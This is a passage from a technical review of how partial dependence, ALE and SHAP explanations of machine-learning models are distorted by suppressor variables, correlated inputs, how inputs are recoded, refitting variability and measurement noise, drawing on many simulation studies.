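The factor α only sets the scale. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the input that contains only noise gets about as much weight as the informative one. Adding x₂ raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%, although x₂ alone predicts no better than chance.

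| Method | Informative input x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.70x₁ | −0.71x₂ |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.70x₁ | −0.71x₂ |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.70x₁ − 0.22h(x₁) − 0.36x₂ | 0.22h(x₁) − 0.36x₂ |

Here h(x₁) = x₁ − E[z | x₁] is the best estimate of the noise in x₁ from x₁ alone. The general formulas for the coefficients 0.22 and 0.36 are ½αc² and ½αcs₁/s₂.

For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the marginal SHAP values are 1.41 and −0.71, and the conditional ones are 0.82 and −0.13. Conditional SHAP gives the suppressor, x₂, less credit here, but its values are harder to interpret. For example, if x₁ is still 2 and x₂ is at its average of 0, the marginal value for x₂ is 0 and the conditional value is +0.23. The conditional value is positive because x₁ = 2 alone suggests that x₁ contains about 1 unit of noise, and x₂ = 0 indicates that there was probably less.

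Wilming and colleagues warn that looking only at the top of a ranking does not solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be twice that of the informative input. Mean absolute SHAP also depends on how widely an input varies, and in this two-input model it always ranks the suppressor second. With more detectors, the suppressor can come first. Suppose ten detectors drift together and each has a little noise of its own. The model averages them, giving each a tenth of the weight, and uses the thermometer alone to correct for the drift. If the drift varies as much as the true concentration, the thermometer's mean absolute SHAP value is about seven times that of any detector.

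### Credit for an input unrelated to the target

The attribution describes the model correctly, because the model does use x₂. This is useful to an engineer deciding which instruments to keep, since accuracy would drop from 97% to 87% without x₂. The suppressor also carries information about the target once x₁ is known. Wilming and colleagues, however, call an input important only if it is related to the target on its own. A scientist who ranks inputs to learn about a chemical has a different purpose from the engineer, and knowing which instruments the model needs doesn't serve it.

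They found four methods that give x₂ exactly zero credit:

- An M-plot shows the average prediction among cases with a given value of the input.
- FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of that average across cases.
- The pattern method uses the covariance between the input and the model's output.
- A version of the Shapley formula divides up R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains, instead of a single prediction.

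The first three give zero because the model has subtracted all the noise that x₁ shares with x₂, which leaves its output uncorrelated with x₂. The R² result depends on using one model for all subsets of inputs. If the analyst trains a new model for each subset, x₂ gets a nonzero value again.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood sugar test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the reading, but one breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes. In the simulation, a reading of 135 implies a 98% probability of diabetes if the patient's carbohydrate intake was 40, but only 2% if it was 90, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. The SHAP values of carbohydrates therefore fall as intake rises, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

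In the second simulation, the SHAP values for a high body mass index have the wrong sign. They are negative, although a high index goes with a higher risk of diabetes. A high index also raises two blood sugar measurements that the model uses, and among patients with the same blood sugar, it makes diabetes less likely.

Martin and Haufe propose calculating each input's relation to the target as if someone had set the other inputs by intervention. A blood sugar level that someone has set carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. The calculation requires a causal graph, which shows what affects what, and data alone generally can't supply one. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the pattern method to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their extension gave less false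 credit than other methods on a set of artificial images, but they tuned its settings extensively on the same benchmark.

### Combinations that never occur

Unrealistic combinations can be common in PD and marginal SHAP. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, pairing their values at random puts about 35% of the pairs outside the region that contains 99% of real cases. The model had almost no training data outside that region.

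In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested the consequences with a target that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and the correlation between two of those five was either 0 or 0.9. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance, the loss of accuracy from shuffling an input's values among the cases. Shuffling creates the same unrealistic combinations as PD and marginal SHAP.

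When all inputs were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, both models ranked that pair above the three other inputs with the same coefficient as the pair, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly, because a straight line keeps the same slope in regions without data.

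A smaller simulation shows how a forest errs on combinations of inputs missing from its training data. The target was x₁ plus noise, while x₂ had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. No training case had a high x₁ and a low x₂. For such a case, some trees relied on splits on x₁ and predicted a high value, while others relied on splits on x₂ and predicted a low one. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction depended on x₂. Neural networks were also unreliable far from the data, but because their predictions varied greatly from one network to the next.

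Premise 2, that the fitted model is close to the regression function, fails here. A test set won't reveal this because test cases come from the same region as the training cases, where the model may be very accurate.

Milder correlations can matter too. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated 50 inputs and a target that was a linear combination of them plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model and compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from SHAP, PD and two other methods. The rank correlation was close to 1 when the inputs were independent, but it typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and was sometimes negative, when the inputs had a median correlation of about 0.20.

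They blame the explanation methods for the wrong ranking, but the experiment doesn't separate errors in those methods from errors in the fitted models. If a model divides an effect wrongly among correlated inputs, even a perfect description of that model would give the wrong ranking.

### What conditional SHAP and ALE repair

Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that it is the right choice for finding which inputs carry information about the prediction, and that extrapolation is a drawback of marginal SHAP for this purpose.

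The drawback of conditional SHAP is that it gives credit to inputs the model does not use, as the earlier example of two equal inputs showed. Nearly as much credit moves when the correlation is 0.9. If the model is exactly f̂ = x₁ and both inputs are standard normal, the conditional SHAP value of the unused x₂ is 0.45x₂. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.50 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂, compared with 0.80 and 0 for marginal SHAP. This transfer of credit happens even when the model is perfect, whereas errors from extrapolation depend on the learning algorithm.

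Cickovic and Serafino also consider conditional SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many inputs. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), marginal SHAP has become the dominant version. People may also prefer methods that use unrealistic combinations because they find them easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest draws each unknown input separately, which breaks more of the links between inputs than marginal SHAP does.

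ALE's short intervals keep its predictions close to real cases, so in the forest example it would mostly avoid the empty corners. It doesn't help with suppressors, though. The thermometer's ALE curve, for example, is the same falling line as its PD curve. When inputs interact, an input's ALE curve also depends on the values of other inputs that tend to accompany it, as in the earlier parabola for the product of two correlated inputs.

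Another possible fix is to draw each ICE curve only over the values that are plausible for that case. Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging the shortened curves. Suppose the prediction is simply x₂, which is positively correlated with x₁. Each ICE curve for x₁ is flat at that case's value of x₂. But the curves at higher values of x₁ come from cases with higher x₂, so the average rises with x₁ even though x₁ has no effect on the prediction. An M-plot has the same problem.

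Analysts can also shuffle or remove an input, train a new model and measure the loss of accuracy. This avoids extrapolation, but it makes correlated inputs look less important, because the new model can use one in place of another. In a linear model, a correlation of 0.9 between two inputs cuts the score of each to 19% of what it would be if they were independent. In Hooker and Mentch's comparison on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it without retraining and low when they retrained. The low rank means that other inputs can replace temperature in the model, so temperature may still affect cycling.

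### Effects that cancel in the average

A PD curve can mislead even when the inputs are independent, because opposite effects can cancel, as in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) shows that the product of two independent inputs, each with mean zero, contributes nothing to any PD curve.

SHAP values do show an effect that cancels out on average. Suppose each dose of fertiliser raises a crop's yield by 5 units in acid soil and lowers it by 5 in alkaline soil, and half the fields have each type. Let x₁ be the dose minus its average, and let x₂ be 1 for acid soil and −1 for alkaline soil. The effect is 5x₁x₂, and the Shapley formula assigns half of it to each input, so a scatter plot of fertiliser's SHAP values against the dose forms an X. Noise makes the pattern harder to find. If 20% of the soil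 records are wrong, the slopes of the ICE curves shrink from ±5 to ±3.

In a plot of marginal SHAP values, cases with the same x₁ but different SHAP values indicate an interaction. With conditional SHAP, correlation alone can cause these differences. The model x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but if the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional SHAP value of x₁ is 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that conditional SHAP can't distinguish inputs that work together from inputs that carry the same information.

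They suggest fitting an additive model, which adds up one curve per input, as a check. If it predicts as well as the complex model, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't detect suppressors. The detector model, for example, is additive, so it would pass.

The table shows what an ideal model's explanation gives x₂ in three simple cases. A scientist who wants to know what affects the target would want this to be zero in the first two cases and nonzero in the third.

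| Method | x₂ is the suppressor above | f̂ = x₁, correlation 0.9 | f̂ = x₁x₂, independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | −0.71x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | −0.71x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | −0.71x₂ | 0 | ½x₁x₂ |
| Conditional SHAP | Depends on both inputs | 0.45x₂ | ½x₁x₂ |
| M-plot | 0 | 0.9x₂ | 0 |

None of the methods gets all three right. Marginal SHAP gets two right, but only because an ideal model extrapolates without error.

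### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose testing how much an explanation conveys by reconstructing the model's predictions from it, which should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its inputs. For PD and ALE, they add up the heights of the inputs' curves at each case's values. For SHAP, they first make a curve for each input by averaging its SHAP values within 20 intervals, then do the same. They calculate R² on new cases, here the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the reconstruction explains.

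When the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence (PD) curves is provably the best possible additive summary of a model. Any remaining error comes from interactions, which no set of one-input curves can show. In five simulations with independent inputs, SHAP was slightly worse than PD every time, by 0.005 on average.

The result was different on 13 real datasets with dependent inputs, where SHAP scored 0.80, ALE 0.71 and PD 0.70. SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13, while the difference between ALE and PD was too small to be reliable. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE benefits from avoiding extrapolation but is hurt by interactions, though they did not test this.

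Much of SHAP's lead seems to come from the heights of the curves rather than their shapes. Allowing each curve to be rescaled by its own constant factor raised PD to 0.805 and SHAP to 0.823, which cut the gap from 0.096 to 0.018.

In simulations with a correlation of 0.85 between all inputs, the same rescaling of PD curves improved the score by 59% for a neural network but by only 4% for a random forest. Dependence harmed the neural network's curves more, probably because a forest can't predict values beyond those in its leaves, while a neural network's output can keep rising or falling outside the data. Selbæk and Hammer did not check this explanation directly either. A scientist who has both kinds of model still has reason to be more careful with the neural network's PD curves.

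An explanation can score highly and still be wrong about the world. For the suppressor model with weights 0.70 and −0.71, PD and marginal SHAP have an R² of 1 because they reconstruct every prediction. The M-plots, which correctly show no relation between x₂ and the target, have an R² of only 0.74.

### Recoding an input

SHAP values also depend on how the analyst records the inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using US census data on 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained boosted-tree models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then grouped ages into ranges.

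One set of experiments used new models trained on the grouped ages. For some people, the rank of age among the inputs changed by as many as 20 places. Where age had been the most important input, it often dropped three to five places. But the new models had less information about each person's age, so they may really have relied on it less. These changes alone don't show that the SHAP values were wrong for any of the models.

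The other experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the SHAP program. Replacing an exact age with the median of its range amounts to adding a measurement error on purpose. For one person, this cut the SHAP value of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth.

A company could hide discrimination by choosing how to group a feature's values. Hwang and colleagues searched for age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible, while the SHAP values still added up to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, putting Black and White people in one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the original data as well as the model.

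Recoding the inputs can change SHAP values even when it loses no information. The laboratory could replace the detector reading with the corrected concentration, which is the reading minus the drift, and keep temperature as an input. The predictions would be identical, but the SHAP value of temperature would change from −2 units per degree to zero.

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether automatically recoding the inputs to reduce their correlations can remove suppressors. Of the five transformations they compared, only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the others can't predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero in the two-input model of Wilming and colleagues. It works because the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict, x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂, is the best classifier up to scale, so the transformation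 makes the correction before training starts.

This does not generally work with more inputs. On small images of block shapes against a smooth noisy background, partial regression was among the least effective of the five transformations. Three that decorrelate all the pixels together made explanations almost as good as those for images with uncorrelated backgrounds, though the benefit varied between explanation methods. A laboratory that knows how its detector drifts should correct the reading itself before training.

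If the model already exists, the laboratory can add the SHAP values of the detector and the thermometer for each case before ranking the inputs. For the linear model here, the total is the same whether the detector reading is raw or corrected.

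## Variation between samples and refitted models

Target noise that averages zero doesn't change what an ideal model learns, but it does change models fitted to limited samples, because each sample contains different noise. Suppose each unit of water adds 2 cm to a plant's growth, the amounts of water have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and growth varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A line fitted to 100 plants then has a slope between 1.4 and 2.6 in 95% of samples. The errors in the slope average zero over many samples, but a scientist usually has only one sample.

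Errors that average zero can still inflate mean absolute SHAP values, especially in small samples. Suppose a second input has the same spread as water but no effect on growth. Its fitted coefficient is typically about 0.24 above or below zero, so its mean absolute SHAP value averages 0.19 cm instead of 0. Halving that average would require four times as many plants.

### Four parts of the error

Heiß and colleagues divide the error of an estimated PD curve into four parts. Imagine repeating the whole procedure many times: draw a sample, train a model, compute the curve and compare it at some value x with the PD of the true regression function. The mean squared error is then

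$$(\text{model bias}+\text{estimation bias})^2+\text{model variance}+\text{estimation variance}$$

*Model bias* is the error that remains after averaging over all possible fitted models. For PD, this is the model's own bias averaged over the other inputs. For ALE, it comes from places where the models are, on average, too steep or too flat.

*Estimation bias* is the average difference between the computed curve and the curve the same model would have with unlimited reference cases. PD has no estimation bias if the reference cases are separate from the training data. If they are the training data, PD could in theory have some, because the model has adapted to those cases. ALE also has some bias because its intervals have finite width, and more if an interval contains no cases.

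*Model variance* is the variation in the curve from one fitted model to the next, and it explains the range of slopes from 1.4 to 2.6. Target noise affects model variance most directly. It can also increase model bias indirectly, because tuning tends to choose a smoother, flatter model when the data are noisy.

*Estimation variance* comes from the limited number of reference cases. For PD, it is the variance of the ICE curves at x divided by the number of cases. In the earlier plant model, 3 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the PD slope of water is 2 plus the average fertiliser. If half of all plants get no fertiliser and half get 2 units, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.5 with four random reference plants and 0.1 with 100. Without the interaction, the choice of reference plants could change only the height of the curve, and centring the curve on zero would remove that difference. For ALE, each interval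 uses only the cases inside it, so the variance is roughly proportional to the number of intervals divided by the number of cases.

### Curves from known functions

Heiß and colleagues measured these errors using three known functions. One had two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, one was a standard test function with independent inputs, and one was a physics formula for wave interference. They added two irrelevant inputs to each function and enough noise to the target to give a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, so noise made up about 4% of the target's variance. The samples had 1,250 or 10,000 cases.

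One study trained XGBoost and a generalized additive model (GAM), which here sums smooth curves for single inputs and smooth surfaces for pairs of inputs. Each had a tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. The study repeated every combination 30 times with new data and averaged the errors over a grid of input values.

The function with correlated inputs was x₁ + ½x₂² + x₁x₂, for which the true PD curve of x₁ is a straight line with slope 1. The table shows the errors for x₁ with tuned XGBoost and 10,000 cases, using separate validation data as the reference cases. PD and ALE have different true curves.

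| Curve | Mean squared error | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.1802 | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| ALE | 0.0054 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The error for PD is 33 times that for ALE, and about 98% of it is squared bias. The 30 models therefore produce similar PD curves that are wrong in the same way. This bias probably comes from extrapolation, because x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated. Increasing the sample from 1,250 to 10,000 cases cut the variance by two-thirds but reduced the bias only from 0.54 to 0.42.

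The tuned GAM had a PD error of 0.0020 on the same problem, so the bias depends on the learning algorithm as well as on PD. Models that predicted more accurately did not always have more accurate PD curves. The overfitted XGBoost models predicted worse than the tuned ones, but their PD error for x₁ was smaller (0.10 compared with 0.18). Their PD error for x₂ was larger (0.27 compared with 0.12).

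Heiß and colleagues also compared three ways to choose the reference cases: training on all the data and reusing them as reference cases, setting aside 20% for validation, and cross-validation. In their cross-validation, each of five models is trained on four-fifths of the data, with the remaining fifth as reference cases, and the final curve is the average of the five models' curves. The table shows the total variance for one input of the standard test function, with XGBoost and 1,250 cases.

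| Curve and model | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| PD, tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |

Estimating partial dependence by cross-validation instead of on the training data nearly halved its variance for the overfitted models but reduced it by only 12% for the tuned ones. Accumulated local effects (ALE) did badly on the validation data because the 250 cases were spread over about 100 intervals, leaving only two or three in each.

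Cross-validation did not reduce the bias. In the example with correlated inputs, the PD bias for x₁ was between 0.41 and 0.42 for all three choices. Using the training data as reference cases therefore added no noticeable bias, and Heiß and colleagues consider it safe in practice. They kept the noise at one low level, though, and measured all inputs exactly. Their results don't show how the errors grow with noise, or whether the training data are still safe to use when a model has memorised much noisier targets.

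### Confidence bands that include refitting

Analysts often compute a confidence band around a PD curve by dividing the standard deviation of the ICE curves by the square root of the number of reference cases. This band measures only estimation variance. For the line fitted to 100 plants, the ICE curves are parallel, so the band has zero width after centring, although another sample could easily have given a slope of 1.4 or 2.6. With a more complex model, the band has some width, but it shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds reference cases, even if the model is poor.

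Molnar and colleagues therefore refit the model m times, typically 15, and compute a PD curve from each refit. Their band at x is

$$\overline{PD}(x)\pm t\sqrt{\left(\frac1m+c\right)S^2(x)}$$

where the first term is the average of the curves, S² is their variance, and t is the usual multiplier for a confidence interval. If each refit used a completely new sample, c would be zero. In practice, the refits use overlapping parts of one dataset, so they resemble each other more than models from independent samples would. To correct for this, Molnar and colleagues set c to the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. With 15 refits on random 63% subsamples, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

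The test of the bands used two known functions with linear models, decision trees and random forests. A 95% band should contain the target curve 95% of the time. The bands contained it 33% to 59% of the time without the correction and 80% to 98% of the time with it. Adding refits beyond about 20 hardly improved the bands, because more refits provide no new data. The target was the average curve over all possible refits, not the true curve, so even a band with perfect coverage does not account for model bias.

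Leaving the choice of reference cases out of the uncertainty calculation is also a mistake. In another simulation, bands based only on the uncertainty of a linear model's coefficients covered the true curve 34% to 35% of the time. In a linear model, the choice of reference cases affects only the height of the curve, so the omission matters less to a scientist interested in the slope.

Refitting changed the results for the heart disease data discussed earlier. The average curve of 15 random forests still rose with age, but the small bump became smoother, which suggests that it was partly due to chance in one fit. In the importance ranking, a single forest placed cholesterol near the top, while the refits ranked sex and a measurement of the heart's response to exercise higher.

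Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024) use the bootstrap in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*. They draw as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. They then refit the model, compute the PD curve from the new rows, and repeat. Each row keeps the noise in its target, so the spread of the curves reflects both that noise and the choice of rows.

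One test of the method used linear regression, for which standard errors have a known formula, on 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. The partial dependence slopes matched the coefficients, and the bootstrap standard errors were within about 12% of the formula's. With a support vector machine, a method that fits smooth curves, the predicted price rose with lot size up to about 15,000 square feet. Beyond that size, the band included zero.

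Bootstrapping one kind of model doesn't show how much Shapley values vary between kinds of model. In the same study, the support vector machine and a boosted-tree model predicted new sales about equally well, explaining 84% of the variance in log price. But the boosted-tree model's Shapley values for age corresponded to a predicted price about 20% lower for houses over 80 years old, while the support vector machine's hardly changed with age. Cook and colleagues note that the support vector machine's values had wide bootstrap intervals, which they think better tuning might have narrowed.

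### Rankings that change between runs

SHAP values can vary between runs even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a model confidently rejected. In one run, the top three inputs were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

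To find out why SHAP explanations vary, researchers in one study ran SHAP five times on a fixed model, each time with 100 new reference cases. Separately, they kept the SHAP settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. They tested five kinds of model on four datasets of 392 to 45,960 people. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, and rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. This makes sense because a larger training set makes the model more stable, but SHAP used only 100 reference cases whatever the size of the dataset.

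The least stable results came from a neural network trained on a large credit dataset. Two runs of SHAP on the same person and the same model ranked different inputs first 42.9% of the time. The SHAP values changed little between runs, but several inputs had values of similar size, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Reporting the values and their spread over several runs is therefore less misleading than reporting only the order.

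SHAP values can easily be made more repeatable without becoming more accurate. The software can summarise the training data with K-Means cluster centres, which Hwang and colleagues found greatly reduced the variation between runs. They also compared the results with SHAP values based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three inputs differed from the full-data results by more than the chosen threshold in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, but in only 6% with random reference cases. Cluster centres are averages, and the model's output for an average person may be quite different from its outputs for the real people in the cluster.

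For a fixed model, using more random reference cases reduces the variation that comes from sampling them, but takes more computing time. Variation between fitted models is harder to reduce because it comes partly from the training data.

### First-mover bias in boosted trees

When two inputs are nearly identical, a decision tree can split on either, and noise in the sample may determine which fits slightly better. In gradient boosting, each tree predicts the residuals of the earlier trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that these residuals make later trees more likely to split on the input that the first trees used. Over thousands of trees, that input receives most of the SHAP credit, although the other input might have received it with a different sample or random seed.

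The simulation used 5,000 cases with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. The target depended on the average of each group, so all the inputs in a group mattered equally. Stability was measured as the average rank correlation between importance rankings over 50 repetitions, each with new data. The researchers who ran the simulation also developed DASH, one of the methods in the table. DASH trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, selects accurate models that differ from each other, and averages their SHAP values.

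| Explained model or models | Stability, correlation 0 within groups | Stability, correlation 0.9 within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 |

The largest single model was the least stable, and averaging over seeds worked as well as DASH. These results alone are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Averaging 30 models reduces random variation whatever its cause, and half of the gap between the largest model and the average over seeds existed even without correlation. The largest model also predicted worse than the others.

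In a second test, Caraker and colleagues varied the number of trees and measured the share of a group's importance that went to its top input. In a single model, this share grew steadily with the number of trees. It stayed constant when they spread the same total number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

When models were trained on every combination of seven samples and seven random seeds, the seed caused 41% of the variation in importance for the best single model, and the sample caused 38%. DASH reduced the variation due to the seed by 86%, but the variation due to the sample by only 31%. A scientist who retrains a model with new seeds on the same data will therefore miss much of the uncertainty, including most of the uncertainty caused by target noise.

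On measurements of breast tumours, where 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9, stability rose from 0.38 for the best single model to 0.86 for the average over seeds and 0.93 for DASH. Caraker and colleagues changed only the seeds in their tests on real data, so these figures don't show how much the ranking would change with different patients. A random forest also reached 0.92, but its score was close to zero in a test that removed inputs. Caraker and colleagues conclude that its explanations were stable but not sensitive to what each input contributes.

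Averaging over models also can't identify which of several correlated inputs is the real cause. In the simulation, all five inputs in a group mattered equally, so dividing the credit equally was right. If only one of them had affected the target, averaging would still tend to give the other four some of its credit. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy measure rewards an equal division rather than a uniquely correct one.

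### Scoring inputs by their stability

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability into the ranking itself. They refit the model on many bootstrap samples and add up the absolute SHAP values of each input over the cases that the sample left out. The score of input j is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where P₀ⱼ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the nonzero totals, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the totals. The fraction equals mⱼ × mⱼ/sⱼ, the typical size of the total multiplied by its signal-to-noise ratio. An input therefore scores high if the models use it often, strongly and consistently.

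In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 inputs, only ten inputs were related to the target. With 1,000 refits of XGBoost, eight of these ten were among the top 12, and the lowest of the ten ranked 85th. With only ten refits, there were again eight in the top 12, but the lowest ranked 317th. A single run of SHAP put five in the top 12 and ranked the strongest one 669th. (The paper's text counts four in the top 12, but its table lists five.)

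The single run can't have been typical, because the strongest input had a nonzero total in every one of the 1,000 refits, so the comparison shows only how badly one run can go. The simulation also suits the method, since the irrelevant inputs were random and different ones look important in different samples. But when an input gains credit because of a flaw in the data, the models use it in every refit, and RoSHAP scores it higher for being consistent.

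### Unstable values for uncertain cases

Stability can also mean that similar cases get similar explanations. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, relate this to aleatoric uncertainty, the unpredictability that remains however much training data there is. They compared each case with 30 slightly altered copies and recorded the largest change in the SHAP values relative to the change in the inputs. Cases with more aleatoric uncertainty tended to have larger changes. For these cases, they suggest showing the most similar training case from another class instead of SHAP values. When uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, they suggest giving no explanation.

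The result is relevant to measurement error because a small error in a case's recorded inputs acts like one of these altered copies. But it does not show that noisier targets make SHAP values less stable. A typical probability curve is steepest near ½, where the class is also most uncertain, so SHAP values on the probability scale would change fastest there even with perfect labels. For an ideal model, randomly flipping labels increases the uncertainty but shrinks all the SHAP values, so they change more slowly.

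Hwang and colleagues found a similar but less regular pattern when they reran SHAP on fixed models. Explanations generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1. On the large credit dataset, however, several kinds of model had less stable rankings for the confident predictions.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

If refitted models give very different explanations, the data don't determine the explanation and a scientist shouldn't rely on any one of them. But agreement between refits doesn't show that an explanation is correct. For the plants at the start of this section, the table shows the range that contains the fitted slope in 95% of samples when each unit of water truly adds 2 cm.

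| Measurements | 100 plants | 2,500 plants |
|---|---|---|
| All exact | 1.4 to 2.6 | 1.88 to 2.12 |
| Water meter whose errors vary as much as the true amounts | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Growth sensor that reads 0.5 cm too high per unit of water | 1.9 to 3.1 | 2.38 to 2.62 |

With 2,500 plants, the models agree closely in every row, but only those in the first row are right. The noisy meter gives a narrower range than the exact one because its errors spread out the recorded amounts of water, and a wider spread makes the fitted line vary less between samples. Judging the meters by repeatability would therefore favour the worse one. A bootstrap has the same weakness because each resampled plant keeps its faulty reading.

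Rankings can be just as consistently wrong. In the earlier example with a cheap soil probe, humidity ranked above moisture, although only moisture affected growth. If growth also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, humidity comes first in more than 99% of samples of 1,000 plants, and larger samples make this wrong order even more likely.

Comparing different kinds of model can reveal some of the bias that comes from the learning algorithm, as it would have for the XGBoost and GAM curves at a correlation of 0.9. It doesn't reveal errors in the readings from the meter, the growth sensor or the soil probe, because every model is trained on the same readings.

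## Experiments that add noise and know the truth

In a simulation, researchers choose the true relationship, so they can compare a model's explanation with it. This can reveal errors that refitting the model many times can't, because all the refits share them. Several groups have added noise, irrelevant inputs or gaps to simulated data and measured the effect on the explanations. Most also recorded how well the models predicted, so their results help to show whether accurate models have correct explanations.

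### What accuracy can guarantee

In one situation, accurate predictions do guarantee an accurate explanation. Suppose the inputs are independent, and let δ² be the average squared difference between the fitted model f̂ and the regression function f. As shown earlier, the error in a marginal SHAP value is the SHAP value of f̂ − f. With independent inputs, f̂ − f splits into uncorrelated pieces, one for each input and each combination of inputs, and the Shapley formula divides each piece equally among the inputs involved. It follows that

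$$\sum_j E\bigl[(\phi_j(\hat f)-\phi_j(f))^2\bigr]\le\delta^2$$

The squared errors of all the SHAP values therefore add up to at most δ² on average. The squared error of each PD curve, averaged over the input's values, is also at most δ².

The mean squared error on a test set is δ² plus the variance of the target around f, which no model can predict, so it does not measure δ² directly. Suppose again that each unit of water adds 2 cm to a plant's growth, water has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and growth varies at random with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The random part has a variance of 9, so a model with a test error of 9.04 has a δ² of 0.04, and its SHAP values are typically within 0.2 cm of the correct ones. This model explains only 30% of the variance in growth. If growth had the same total variance but no random part, a model could explain 90% of it and still have SHAP errors of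 about 1 cm.

The guarantee therefore depends on how close the model comes to the best achievable accuracy, which scientists rarely know for real data. The guarantee also fails when inputs are correlated, because PD and marginal SHAP then use combinations of inputs that the test set doesn't contain. It doesn't cover measurement errors either, because f describes the data as recorded.

### Where the noise goes

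Some experiments add noise to the training data and fit a new model, while others add noise only to the inputs of a model that is already trained. These two methods can have opposite effects.

For a normally distributed input with a linear effect, adding noise of equal variance only after training leaves the model's slope unchanged but spreads out the recorded values. The input's mean absolute SHAP value therefore rises by 41%. If the training data contain the noise too, the slope halves and the mean absolute SHAP value falls by 29%. Only the second experiment shows how a noisy instrument affects a model trained on its measurements.

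*Towards Quality Measures for xAI algorithms* (2024) tests how stable SHAP values are under three kinds of noise at four strengths, using four datasets. A stability test like this compares an explanation with an earlier one instead of with the truth.

The experiments in the rest of this section all change the training data.

### A simulated steel furnace

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) used a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace, which melts steel, to produce about 10,000 cases. The target was the carbon content of the steel, and the inputs included the arc's power and the oxygen flow. The simulation also calculated how sensitive the carbon content was to each input, so they could compare the explanations with the true sensitivities. They made a second, simpler dataset of 5,000 cases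 from a quadratic function of two inputs, each uniformly distributed between −5 and 5.

They added Gaussian noise to the training inputs, with a standard deviation equal to a chosen fraction of the input's range. For the uniform inputs, a fraction of 0.1 gives an attenuation factor λ of 0.89, and a fraction of 0.5 gives 0.25. They trained the model on 90% of the cases and explained its predictions for the other 10%, whose inputs had no added noise. They repeated this 50 times.

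They scored each explanation in three steps:

1. Multiply the number that the explanation gives each input by the input's value.
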